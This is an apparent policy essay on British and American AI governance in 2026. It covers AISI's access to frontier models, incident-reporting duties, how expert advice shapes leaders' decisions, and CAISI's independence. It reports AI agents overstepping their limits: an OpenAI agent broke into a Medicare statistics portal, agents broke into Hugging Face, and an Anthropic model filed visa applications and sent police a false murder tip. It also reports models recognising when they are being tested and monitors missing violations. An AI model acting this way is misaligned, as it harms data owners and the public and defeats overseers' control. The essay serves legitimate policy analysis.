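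The next day, AI minister Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government had been working with the developers and Washington to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he named no model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that had received the American request, although Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had been out for almost three weeks. He also did not say whether AISI had received Argon before its release, or how long it would have with future models.

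His statement included no plan for a law on access. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He praised the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, as an example of the expert institutions that make laws work. The inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, and AISI has no equivalent right.

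### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get unpublished data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

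| Stage | Dates | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | Live monitoring of agents |
| OpenAI had recorded it but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| One agency had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A staffed contact point for AI incidents |

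OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach for more than half of those 92 days. Its security team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A law that required a report within three days of discovery would have removed most of the delay after discovery, but it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach.

The Australian government caused the third delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, collects security tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and nobody noticed it until a routine check on Friday afternoon. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had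 taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. Both complaints were fair, but even a company that wanted to do better would have needed to know whom to contact.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The agent involved was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. Australia could have tested every OpenAI product before release and still have known nothing about this agent.

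### The redacted evidence

METR's work at Anthropic later in the year shows how much an outsider can see with a company's cooperation. For eleven weeks from mid-August, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

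METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A government planning its tests would like to narrow that range, because a year's progress would equal about 16 months at the earlier rate if the low figure is right, and 36 months if the high one is.

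METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", which limits the usefulness of the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

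This is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, because a recipe for faster AI research could help less careful companies. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each consideration influenced the decision. Either way, the case against showing the evidence to a few officials in confidence is much weaker, and a government with good access would ask for that.

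A second METR review shows what officials could miss by reading only a company's public documents. METR had both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Although the threshold is public, only someone with the internal data can challenge the company on whether its models have crossed it.

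### Duties to report incidents

In March 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms AISI had for receiving systematic information about incidents with autonomous AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Narayan replied that AISI "collaborates with leading AI developers" and that this "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks" (Parallel Parliament reproduces the exchange). Most of his answer described what AISI learns from its own tests and research and passes on to departments. He named no channel for reporting incidents to AISI, although such reports would often come from companies that use AI and have no relationship with it.

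In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked a similar question. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan gave a partial answer in an October statement. The government was considering how companies could identify and report near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, and was developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

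On 9 October the leaders of the president's Super Intelligence Force declared that "SI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

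It is doubtful that this is a legal requirement. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement and noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement also does not define an incident or cite a statute. The force referred to the president's memorandum of understanding with the companies, and the September accord created no legal duty. Still, developers had seen in June that the administration could use export controls against one of them, so few would treat the demand as optional. To encourage reporting, the force urged agencies in November to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

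California and New York have firmer rules. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours from 2027. Both laws carry fines. But California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach might not have counted. Even if it had, the California office would not have been obliged to tell the Australian government.

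Aviation has long rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. American pilots who break a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. NASA removes names before sharing its findings, and pilots are more willing to confide in it because it does not regulate them. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI scheme would need similar limits, since otherwise a company could be reckless with its agents and avoid punishment by reporting the results. Leniency is probably justified for near misses, because the developer may be the only party that knows about them.

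### Trust and refusal

Supporters of voluntary access argue, with good evidence, that companies share more, and sooner, with testers they trust. AISI received Mythos Preview while it was closed to the public and reported on it within a week of the announcement. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic without any legal power. A law can require a company to hand over a document, but legislators cannot list in advance every log that will turn out to matter.

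There is also an economic argument that companies will submit their models for testing without being required to. If testing costs little and everyone knows a company could have submitted its model, people will assume that a company that refuses has something to hide. Companies with safe models will therefore submit them, and soon only those with the least safe models will refuse. The argument fails when a company has another plausible reason to refuse. Anthropic had a strong one in September 2026 because the White House had asked it to refuse, so outsiders could not infer anything about the safety of Mythos 5.1 from the fact that AISI had not tested it.

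Critics of voluntary access can cite that month's events as the failure they had predicted. AISI lost access to two leading developers' newest models because of a request from a foreign government, and nothing in British law gave it grounds to object. METR's redactions are a milder case of the same weakness, because the company decided how much of the evidence the public would see.

A British law would have fixed less of this than the critics suggest. A duty to submit models before selling them in the UK would deal with a developer that simply preferred not to cooperate, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. If the US government backed its request with export controls, a developer would face a British order to hand over the model and an American order not to. It would probably obey the government with more power over it and release the model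 in Britain late or not at all. Only diplomacy could have resolved the dispute, and it did so about a month after the first refusal.

Legal powers are more useful for obtaining a company's own records. METR got a close look at Anthropic because the company trusted it, but Australia had no testers inside OpenAI and waited for the company to find the breach and notify it. A legal duty to keep logs of what internal agents do, and to report break-ins to the victim's government within days, would put little burden on an honest developer. It would also apply to companies that have no relationship with a testing body.

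Without legislation, AISI could publish for every major release whether it received the model, how many days it had, which levels of access it got and what the developer refused. METR insisted on a similar right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has already acknowledged publicly that it did not get Anthropic's model in September. If AISI published this information routinely, a minister reading its results would know which models were missing, and a developer would have to explain why.

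## Does expert advice change what leaders decide?

A government can hire good testers, get them early access to models and still ignore what they find. In November 2026 Burnham appeared to act on AISI's advice. Its directors wrote to him on Sunday the 29th. On Monday he read MPs parts of the letter and published it, along with four principles for controlling AI and a plan for a new Cabinet committee.

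### The letter of 29 November 2026

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. At the extreme, AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with high uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

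The experts were more definite about current safeguards. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A minister can rely on this view without a forecast of how fast AI will improve, because it describes what researchers have so far failed to show.

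The German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) summarises the evidence behind the letter. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI models were leading 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

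Other evidence concerned oversight. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When the same model checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, which should have helped. Anthropic's monitoring system had flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, but staff had looked at only about 50. If 1% of the flagged records contained a serious problem and staff picked 50 at random, they would have a 60% chance of seeing none of them. Anthropic presumably has a better way of choosing records, but 50 is still a small sample.

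The companies supplied the figures on automation, which AISI could not have obtained by testing models. A company looking for investors may want to report that AI does a quarter of its research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which gives the claim some independent support, though METR also depended on Anthropic's data.

### What the letter changed

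Burnham was appearing before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other Commons committees. According to Byrne's published transcript, he told them to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". His four principles were that humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, that developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and that AI should be a force for good. He suggested that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". This went further than the press notice, in which his office said only that experts could make checks.

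The letter probably doesn't account for all of this, since Downing Street is unlikely to have designed it overnight. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before AISI wrote, and much of the policy predated even those conversations. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" and that the announcement came from conversations with the companies and other leaders as well as from AISI.

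| Step on 30 November | What already existed | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the letter | AISI regularly published its test results | The public could read AISI's advice to the prime minister a day after he received it |
| Four principles | A promise in September to seek global principles and standards; similar proposals from the Commons business committee on 18 November | The principles themselves, with the prime minister's backing |
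| Cabinet committee on AI | The AI Taskforce, which had reported to the prime minister since the summer | A group of ministers for AI alone, with the prime minister in the chair |
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda | Burnham's announcement at the United Nations on 22 September | A proposed "Manchester Compact" built on the four principles |
| International standards | AISI's work on best practice, described on 12 October | A promise to publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami |

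The G20 plan is the clearest case of something the letter did not cause. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported the plan two months before the letter, and B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quoted Burnham promising the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the centre of Britain's presidency in 2027. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also described the standards work seven weeks before the letter, as a response to rapid progress in AI and a way to help deliver a commitment from his UN speech. The institute added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

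The letter itself probably affected timing and emphasis. It gave Burnham a public document to quote when he said that humans might lose control of AI, a claim that is awkward for a prime minister to make on his own authority. AISI's influence over several months may have been larger than any one letter's. When Burnham took office in July, his priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care, according to Ball. By November he found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance. But other things had happened too, including a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, so AISI was not solely responsible for changing his mind.

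The new committee matters because it gives proposals that AISI supports a clear route to ministers' agreement. The AI Taskforce, which Burnham had created in July to lead the government's overall strategy, can prepare a policy and press departments to act, but only ministers can agree to it. The Cabinet Office described the taskforce's purpose mainly in terms of growth, prosperity and better public services. Its chair is Lord Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic, and it reports directly to the prime minister. However, both bodies depend on the prime minister's attention, and a successor could quickly abolish them.

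The steps were well suited to an uncertain warning because little would be lost if, for example, a committee met for two years about a danger that then faded. But none of the steps requires a developer to do anything.

### How "highly uncertain" became "a lot closer"

By the evening, news coverage had lost some of the letter's caution. Burnham read the letter's uncertain passages aloud accurately, with their caveats. Between these passages, he remarked that the prospect of AI improving itself seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed this remark to the letter in a story that The Straits Times carried, but the transcript shows that it was Burnham's own comment on the letter.

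The Prime Minister's Office went further in its press notice, quoting the Prime Minister as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". De Zoete and Burnikell had written that they did not know how far the process would go.

Burnham may have had good grounds for his stronger view, since he had just spoken to two of the people building the systems. But readers of the Reuters story would attribute that view to AISI. If progress then slows, they may conclude that AISI raised a false alarm, although its directors had twice said they were highly uncertain. AISI could protect itself by putting a rough probability next to each main claim. "Highly uncertain" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, and a prime minister might reasonably act differently in each case.

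### The law Labour promised

Burnham did not announce a law on AI models that day. Labour's June 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, was already vaguer. It said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and did not include an AI bill.

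That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. His bill would have made the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turned AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration and partly to avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also covered copyright, after peers had repeatedly defeated the government over AI companies' use of artists' work.

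Widening the bill in response to the delay was risky because the safety provisions then had to wait for the copyright provisions, which were harder to agree on. The safety provisions concerned a few companies, some of which had already promised much of what the law would require. Copyright set the whole technology industry against musicians, publishers and film-makers.

By July 2026 ministers were talking mostly about getting more people and firms to use AI. Giving evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan said that "the bulk of our focus has been on driving adoption and diffusion". In October Narayan gave Parliament a long list of measures to make the country more resilient to AI, but it did not include a bill on frontier models. On 30 November the only bill that Burnham's office promised to pass was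 the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. It would make a hospital or a water company safer from an AI-powered attack, but would not require a developer to test a model.

Two and a half years after the manifesto, Britain has no law on the most powerful models and no published timetable for one. AISI was reporting on the risks throughout, so ignorance of them does not explain the lack of a law. Ministers cited trade, growth and relations with Washington, which a government is entitled to weigh against expert advice. AISI has not publicly demanded a law.

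The delay may also have done less harm than it seems. Kyle's bill was about testing models before release, but by late 2026 some of the greatest risks came from models that companies used internally for months before release or never released, and a law written in 2024 might have missed those. But Parliament could have passed a short act with basic duties and let ministers add the details later. AISI would then have had a legal right of access to at least some of the models it had to negotiate for in autumn 2026.

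### Three technology secretaries and no department

Sunak created the post of technology secretary in February 2023. Three people held it before Burnham abolished it, or four counting Chloe Smith, who covered Michelle Donelan's maternity leave for about three months.

| Technology secretary | In office | What happened to a law on powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle Donelan | February 2023 to July 2024 | Her white paper proposed no new law at first |
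| Peter Kyle | July 2024 to September 2025 | He promised a bill and then delayed it |
| Liz Kendall | September 2025 to July 2026 | She introduced no bill |
| None | Since July 2026 | The AI minister has introduced no bill |

Parliamentary records show the turnover clearly. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Kyle on 3 December 2024 (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024) and Kendall exactly a year later (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). The senior civil servant beside the minister had also changed, from Sarah Munby to Emran Mian. Kendall left the government in July 2026 (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*), and by 3 December that year nobody held the job.

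The three secretaries lasted just under 14 months on average. If a minister with that average has the same chance of leaving every month, the chance of staying for two years is about one in six, though three people are too few for a precise estimate. A technical bill can easily take two years to consult on, draft, agree with the Treasury and other departments, and take through both Houses. Even this rough estimate suggests that most ministers who start such a bill will not be there to finish it. They get little credit for the slow early work, and a successor who has promised nothing can drop the bill without embarrassment.

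Long projects can survive turnover among ministers. The government published its white paper on online safety in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, under the fifth secretary of state and fourth prime minister to deal with it. Parents and children's charities kept pressure on each of them. The AI bill had no comparable public campaign, and powerful companies would have been just as happy without the bill.

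There was also some continuity at a more junior level. Narayan has been the minister responsible for AI since September 2025, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Burnham promoted him in July, and he now attends Cabinet. But as Wilson (2026) pointed out in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, he is only a minister of state and has no department of his own. If he wants a bill, he has to persuade secretaries of state who have larger budgets and their own bills to pass.

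The reorganisation itself took up time. A consultant who works with the government told Ball in July that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October, "while everyone shuffles the deckchairs". On 10 September, more than seven weeks after Burnham broke up the department, it was still not settled which departments would take some of its policy areas, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). The Cabinet Office had taken charge of AI strategy, but the business department kept AI growth, innovation and infrastructure. The web page with AISI's letter to Burnham still described the institute as part of the old department.

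Staff had already been through a reorganisation in July 2024, when Starmer's government moved the Government Digital Service, which runs online public services, from the Cabinet Office into the technology department. MPs later found that the move had caused operational delays, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. Laura Gilbert, a former director of the government's AI incubator, told Computer Weekly that staff affected by that move had finally switched to new laptops the same week Burnham moved them again. Dunlop wrote that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that any reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

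Yet the same reorganisation put AISI in the department that serves the prime minister, and four months later its directors were writing to him directly. This direct access may explain why the government responded to the letter in a day but failed to produce a bill in two and a half years. A prime minister can make a speech, publish a letter or create a committee alone, but to get a law passed, an adviser has to persuade a series of ministers, and then their replacements when they change posts.

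### BSE and the missing second sentence

British governments have also received expert advice, believed they were following it and still made serious mistakes. In November 1986 government vets identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease of cattle. The agriculture ministry did not consult the health department about the risk to people until March 1988, 16 months later.

Ministers then asked a small working party under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to assess the danger from BSE. In February 1989 its members reported that the disease was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

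In October 2000, Lord Phillips, the judge who led the public inquiry into BSE, reported that people in government had cited the working party for years as if it had proved scientifically that the risk was remote. They repeated its first sentence but forgot the second. In May 1990 a cat died of a similar disease, which suggested that BSE could pass between species. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

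Phillips concluded that the government had not lied. It believed that beef was safe, and it ran what he called a "campaign of reassurance" because it feared an alarmist overreaction. The campaign weakened the precautions. In 1989 the government had banned the riskiest offal from human food, but slaughterhouse workers who kept hearing that beef was safe had little reason to remove it carefully. In 1995 inspectors still found spinal cord attached to carcasses that were supposedly fit to eat. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in the UK.

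The working party had qualified its advice properly, but its report went out of date as evidence arrived, and officials had no strong habit of checking whether its members still agreed with it. Advice about AI goes out of date far sooner. AISI's estimate of how quickly models were improving at cyberattacks changed substantially in two months, so a minister who quotes an AISI finding from the spring should ask in the autumn whether AISI still believes it.

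### Covid and "following the science"

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her report on core decision-making in November 2025. She judged that the governments of the UK had done "too little, too late" in early 2020, and called February a "lost month". She cited modelling which found that a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than it began, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Nobody can check this estimate against what happened, and it depends on how people would have behaved. But the epidemic was growing so fast that even a much lower estimate would mean a serious loss of life.

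The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the government throughout. Hallett thought that SAGE gave high-quality advice very quickly, but that ministers limited its usefulness by not telling it clearly what they wanted to achieve. Scientists can estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but whether to close them depends on whether the government wants to minimise deaths, only to stop hospitals running out of beds, or to put children's education first. Advisers who don't know the government's aim will either hedge or guess, and if they guess, they are making policy without anyone noticing.

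SAGE's range of expertise was also too narrow. It drew mainly on medicine, epidemiology and mathematical modelling, while economic advice came separately through the Treasury. Ministers had to combine the two themselves while exhausted and making decisions every day. In summer 2020 the Treasury made the opposite mistake with Eat Out to Help Out, which subsidised restaurant meals. Vallance told the inquiry that the scientific advisers had not known about the scheme before the government announced it. Hallett recommended recruiting SAGE's experts more openly and from a wider range of people.

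Some ministers also found the advice hard to understand. Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was "bamboozled" by the graphs. Even a briefing with all the right caveats can fail if the reader cannot tell a forecast from a worst case.

Throughout this period ministers claimed to be "following the science". The phrase reassured people, but it also suggested that scientists had made the decisions and would be responsible if they went wrong. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that he and Vallance had welcomed the phrase at first but later found it a "millstone". Ministers did not always follow scientific advice. On 21 September 2020 SAGE put a short lockdown at the top of its list of measures to consider immediately, but England's second lockdown did not begin until 45 days later.

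Following the experts' advice would not have been enough, because they underestimated how fast Covid was spreading. In mid-March 2020 SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group, thought infections were doubling every five or six days, but the true figure was closer to three. Over two weeks, infections that double every five days grow about 7-fold, while those that double every three days grow about 25-fold. A minister who asked how the advisers had reached their figure, and what they would expect to see in hospitals if it was wrong, would have been more useful than one who just agreed.

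The same faults could easily affect advice on AI. The government has never said how much risk from a frontier model it will accept, so a minister who asks AISI "Is this model safe to release?" is also asking its scientists to decide how much risk is acceptable. A better request would be: "We want to prevent any large increase in the number of people able to make a biological weapon. Would this model cause one, how sure are you, and would another month of work on its safeguards help?" AISI could answer most of that from its tests. The minister would still have to decide whether a month's delay was justified, with advice from economists and diplomats that AISI cannot give.

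The new Cabinet committee is a sensible place to bring that advice together, and Vallance has seen firsthand what happens when nobody does. To his credit, Burnham presented the four principles as his own choice, not AISI's. That distinction will be harder to keep if the committee ever has to ask a company to delay a popular product, because saying "AISI told us to" would then be convenient.

### Carrying the decision out

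Good advice can change a decision that officials then fail to carry out. The best count of how often this happens with AI policy comes from the United States. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), a Stanford University study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, examined an act of Congress and two executive orders from 2019 and 2020 that told federal agencies what to do about AI. The researchers broke these down into 45 legal requirements and searched public records for evidence that agencies had met each one.

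Fewer than 40% of the requirements (17 at most) could be confirmed as met. Nearly half of the agencies, including some known to use machine learning, had not published the required inventories of how they used AI. The method probably undercounts compliance, because an agency may have met a requirement without publishing evidence of it. That doesn't excuse the missing inventories, since the requirement was to publish them.

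These figures are now dated, but later audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks the government's work for Congress, show the same weakness and a way to correct it. In December 2023 the GAO reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had told it about some 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but that 15 of the 20 had supplied incomplete or inaccurate inventories. In September 2024 it reported that agencies had carried out all 13 of the requirements it examined from President Biden's October 2023 AI order, each due within about five months of the order.

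The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the GAO had chosen management tasks, such as setting up a council or planning how to recruit AI specialists, which are easier than regulating. But Biden's order also gave most tasks a short deadline and a responsible official, and White House staff kept asking about progress. The earlier orders had deadlines too, but they came from an administration that was about to leave office or had other priorities.

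The inventories outlasted Biden's order, because Congress had put them into law in December 2022.

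## Can testing bodies stay independent?

An act of Congress kept the AI inventories going through a change of president, but CAISI had no similar legal protection in 2026. Between April and November, it lost two directors and most of its public reports on individual models. If press accounts are right, it also lost much of its independence from the White House.

Ministers and developers both have reasons to want a testing body's findings changed. A minister may want good news about an industry the government is promoting, or bad news about a company it is fighting. A developer wants a clean result before release. Protecting the body against one group can weaken it against the other. A rule against hiring directors from developers would reduce the companies' influence, but it would also give politicians a respectable reason to remove almost any qualified director. If ministers have no control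 over a testing body, they may also do less to help it when a company refuses to cooperate. After AISI lost early access to American models in September 2026, British ministers lobbied to get it back.

### CAISI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but he was out four days after starting. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports an official's explanation that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a different reason from the Washington Post, that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military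 use of its models. The timing fits the Post's account, but the department did not give that reason.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The pause would last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the central role in testing. CAISI would continue testing for other agencies. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a White House spokeswoman replied only that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

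The pause was partial. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and NIST published CAISI's draft on testing methods in November. But CAISI seems to have stopped publishing its own reports on particular models, such as its 1 May report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd accepted the security case for involving the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that private researchers build on published evaluations, and that CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. This argument is harder for the administration to dismiss than a complaint about transparency, because it appeals to the administration's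 own aim of beating China.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason. An unnamed official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*), although in April a spokesman had called Fall simply "the next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

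On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the changes. Khanna's letter described both directors as forced out, though nobody had shown this in Fall's case (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His point about Chinese propaganda was better supported. Trump's own AI Action Plan required CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate, and CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing them.

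In October, The Information cited an unnamed White House official in reporting that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports may describe the same change. ABC News reported that the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

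The pause in publication is the most credible of the claims that rest on unnamed sources, because anyone can see the gap in CAISI's reports. The reason for Burns's removal and the exact reporting line are less certain.

### What closeness to the president brings

The White House official who spoke to The Information said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The administration's decision in June to impose export controls on Anthropic's models supports this. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found little sign that the results affected the decision. People close to the president made it, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent had worried about what Mythos could do to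 the financial system, and Wiles was receptive, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Testers who worked closer to these officials could at least have shown them the evidence.

Closeness is less likely to bring money, because Congress sets CAISI's budget. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. The largest proposal, $100 million, came from a draft bill by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress. A president who values CAISI can ask Congress for more, but so can a senator who reads its reports, and senators have less to judge it by if it publishes nothing.

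Influence that depends on individual officials also ends when they leave or fall out. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had left the White House by June, another adviser was about to go, and Cairncross and Bessent had clashed. If The Information is right, CAISI's leaders will also answer to Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly stopped CAISI's reports.

A testing body can be close to a head of government and still publish its findings, as AISI has done. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and the institute reported on a series of models during that time. The White House could take advice from CAISI's officials and leave publication decisions to NIST. That would give the president their expertise without letting the president's staff control what everyone else learns.

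### Developers' influence

Most people who can test a frontier model learned how at a developer, so a testing body can hardly avoid hiring them. AISI's leaders have included people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive". The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and that, as of May 2026, it could soon be worth $900 billion.

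Officials who sell their shares in AI companies may still want to work for one later. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, oversaw the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the government test their models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported when she left. According to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, she is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic. There is no sign that she favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI signed an agreement too. Even so, an official who deals with several possible future employers has a reason to stay on good terms with all of them.

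Britain had a similar case in September 2026. Matt Clifford, who chaired the research agency ARIA and had helped build the taskforce that became AISI, joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep the ARIA job, although ARIA buys services from Anthropic. The business department had reviewed the conflict of interest and decided that he could stay if he stepped back from any affected business. Five days after joining Anthropic, he announced that he would leave ARIA, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. He called it his own decision, while the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced it.

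Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and ARIA does not test models. But the department's safeguards did not hold up under a week of questions from Parliament. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal. For the director of a testing body, they should, because recusal would leave the director with too little of the job to do.

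Banning testers from joining a developer straight after leaving government would help, but specialists who already earn less than they would at a developer would resist an unpaid gap. The government could pay them during the ban. At AISI's top salary of £145,000, six months' pay is £72,500. If 15 technical staff left to join developers in a year, this would cost about £1.1 million, or less than 2% of AISI's budget. Six months is also long enough for much of what a tester knows about other developers' unreleased models to go out of date.

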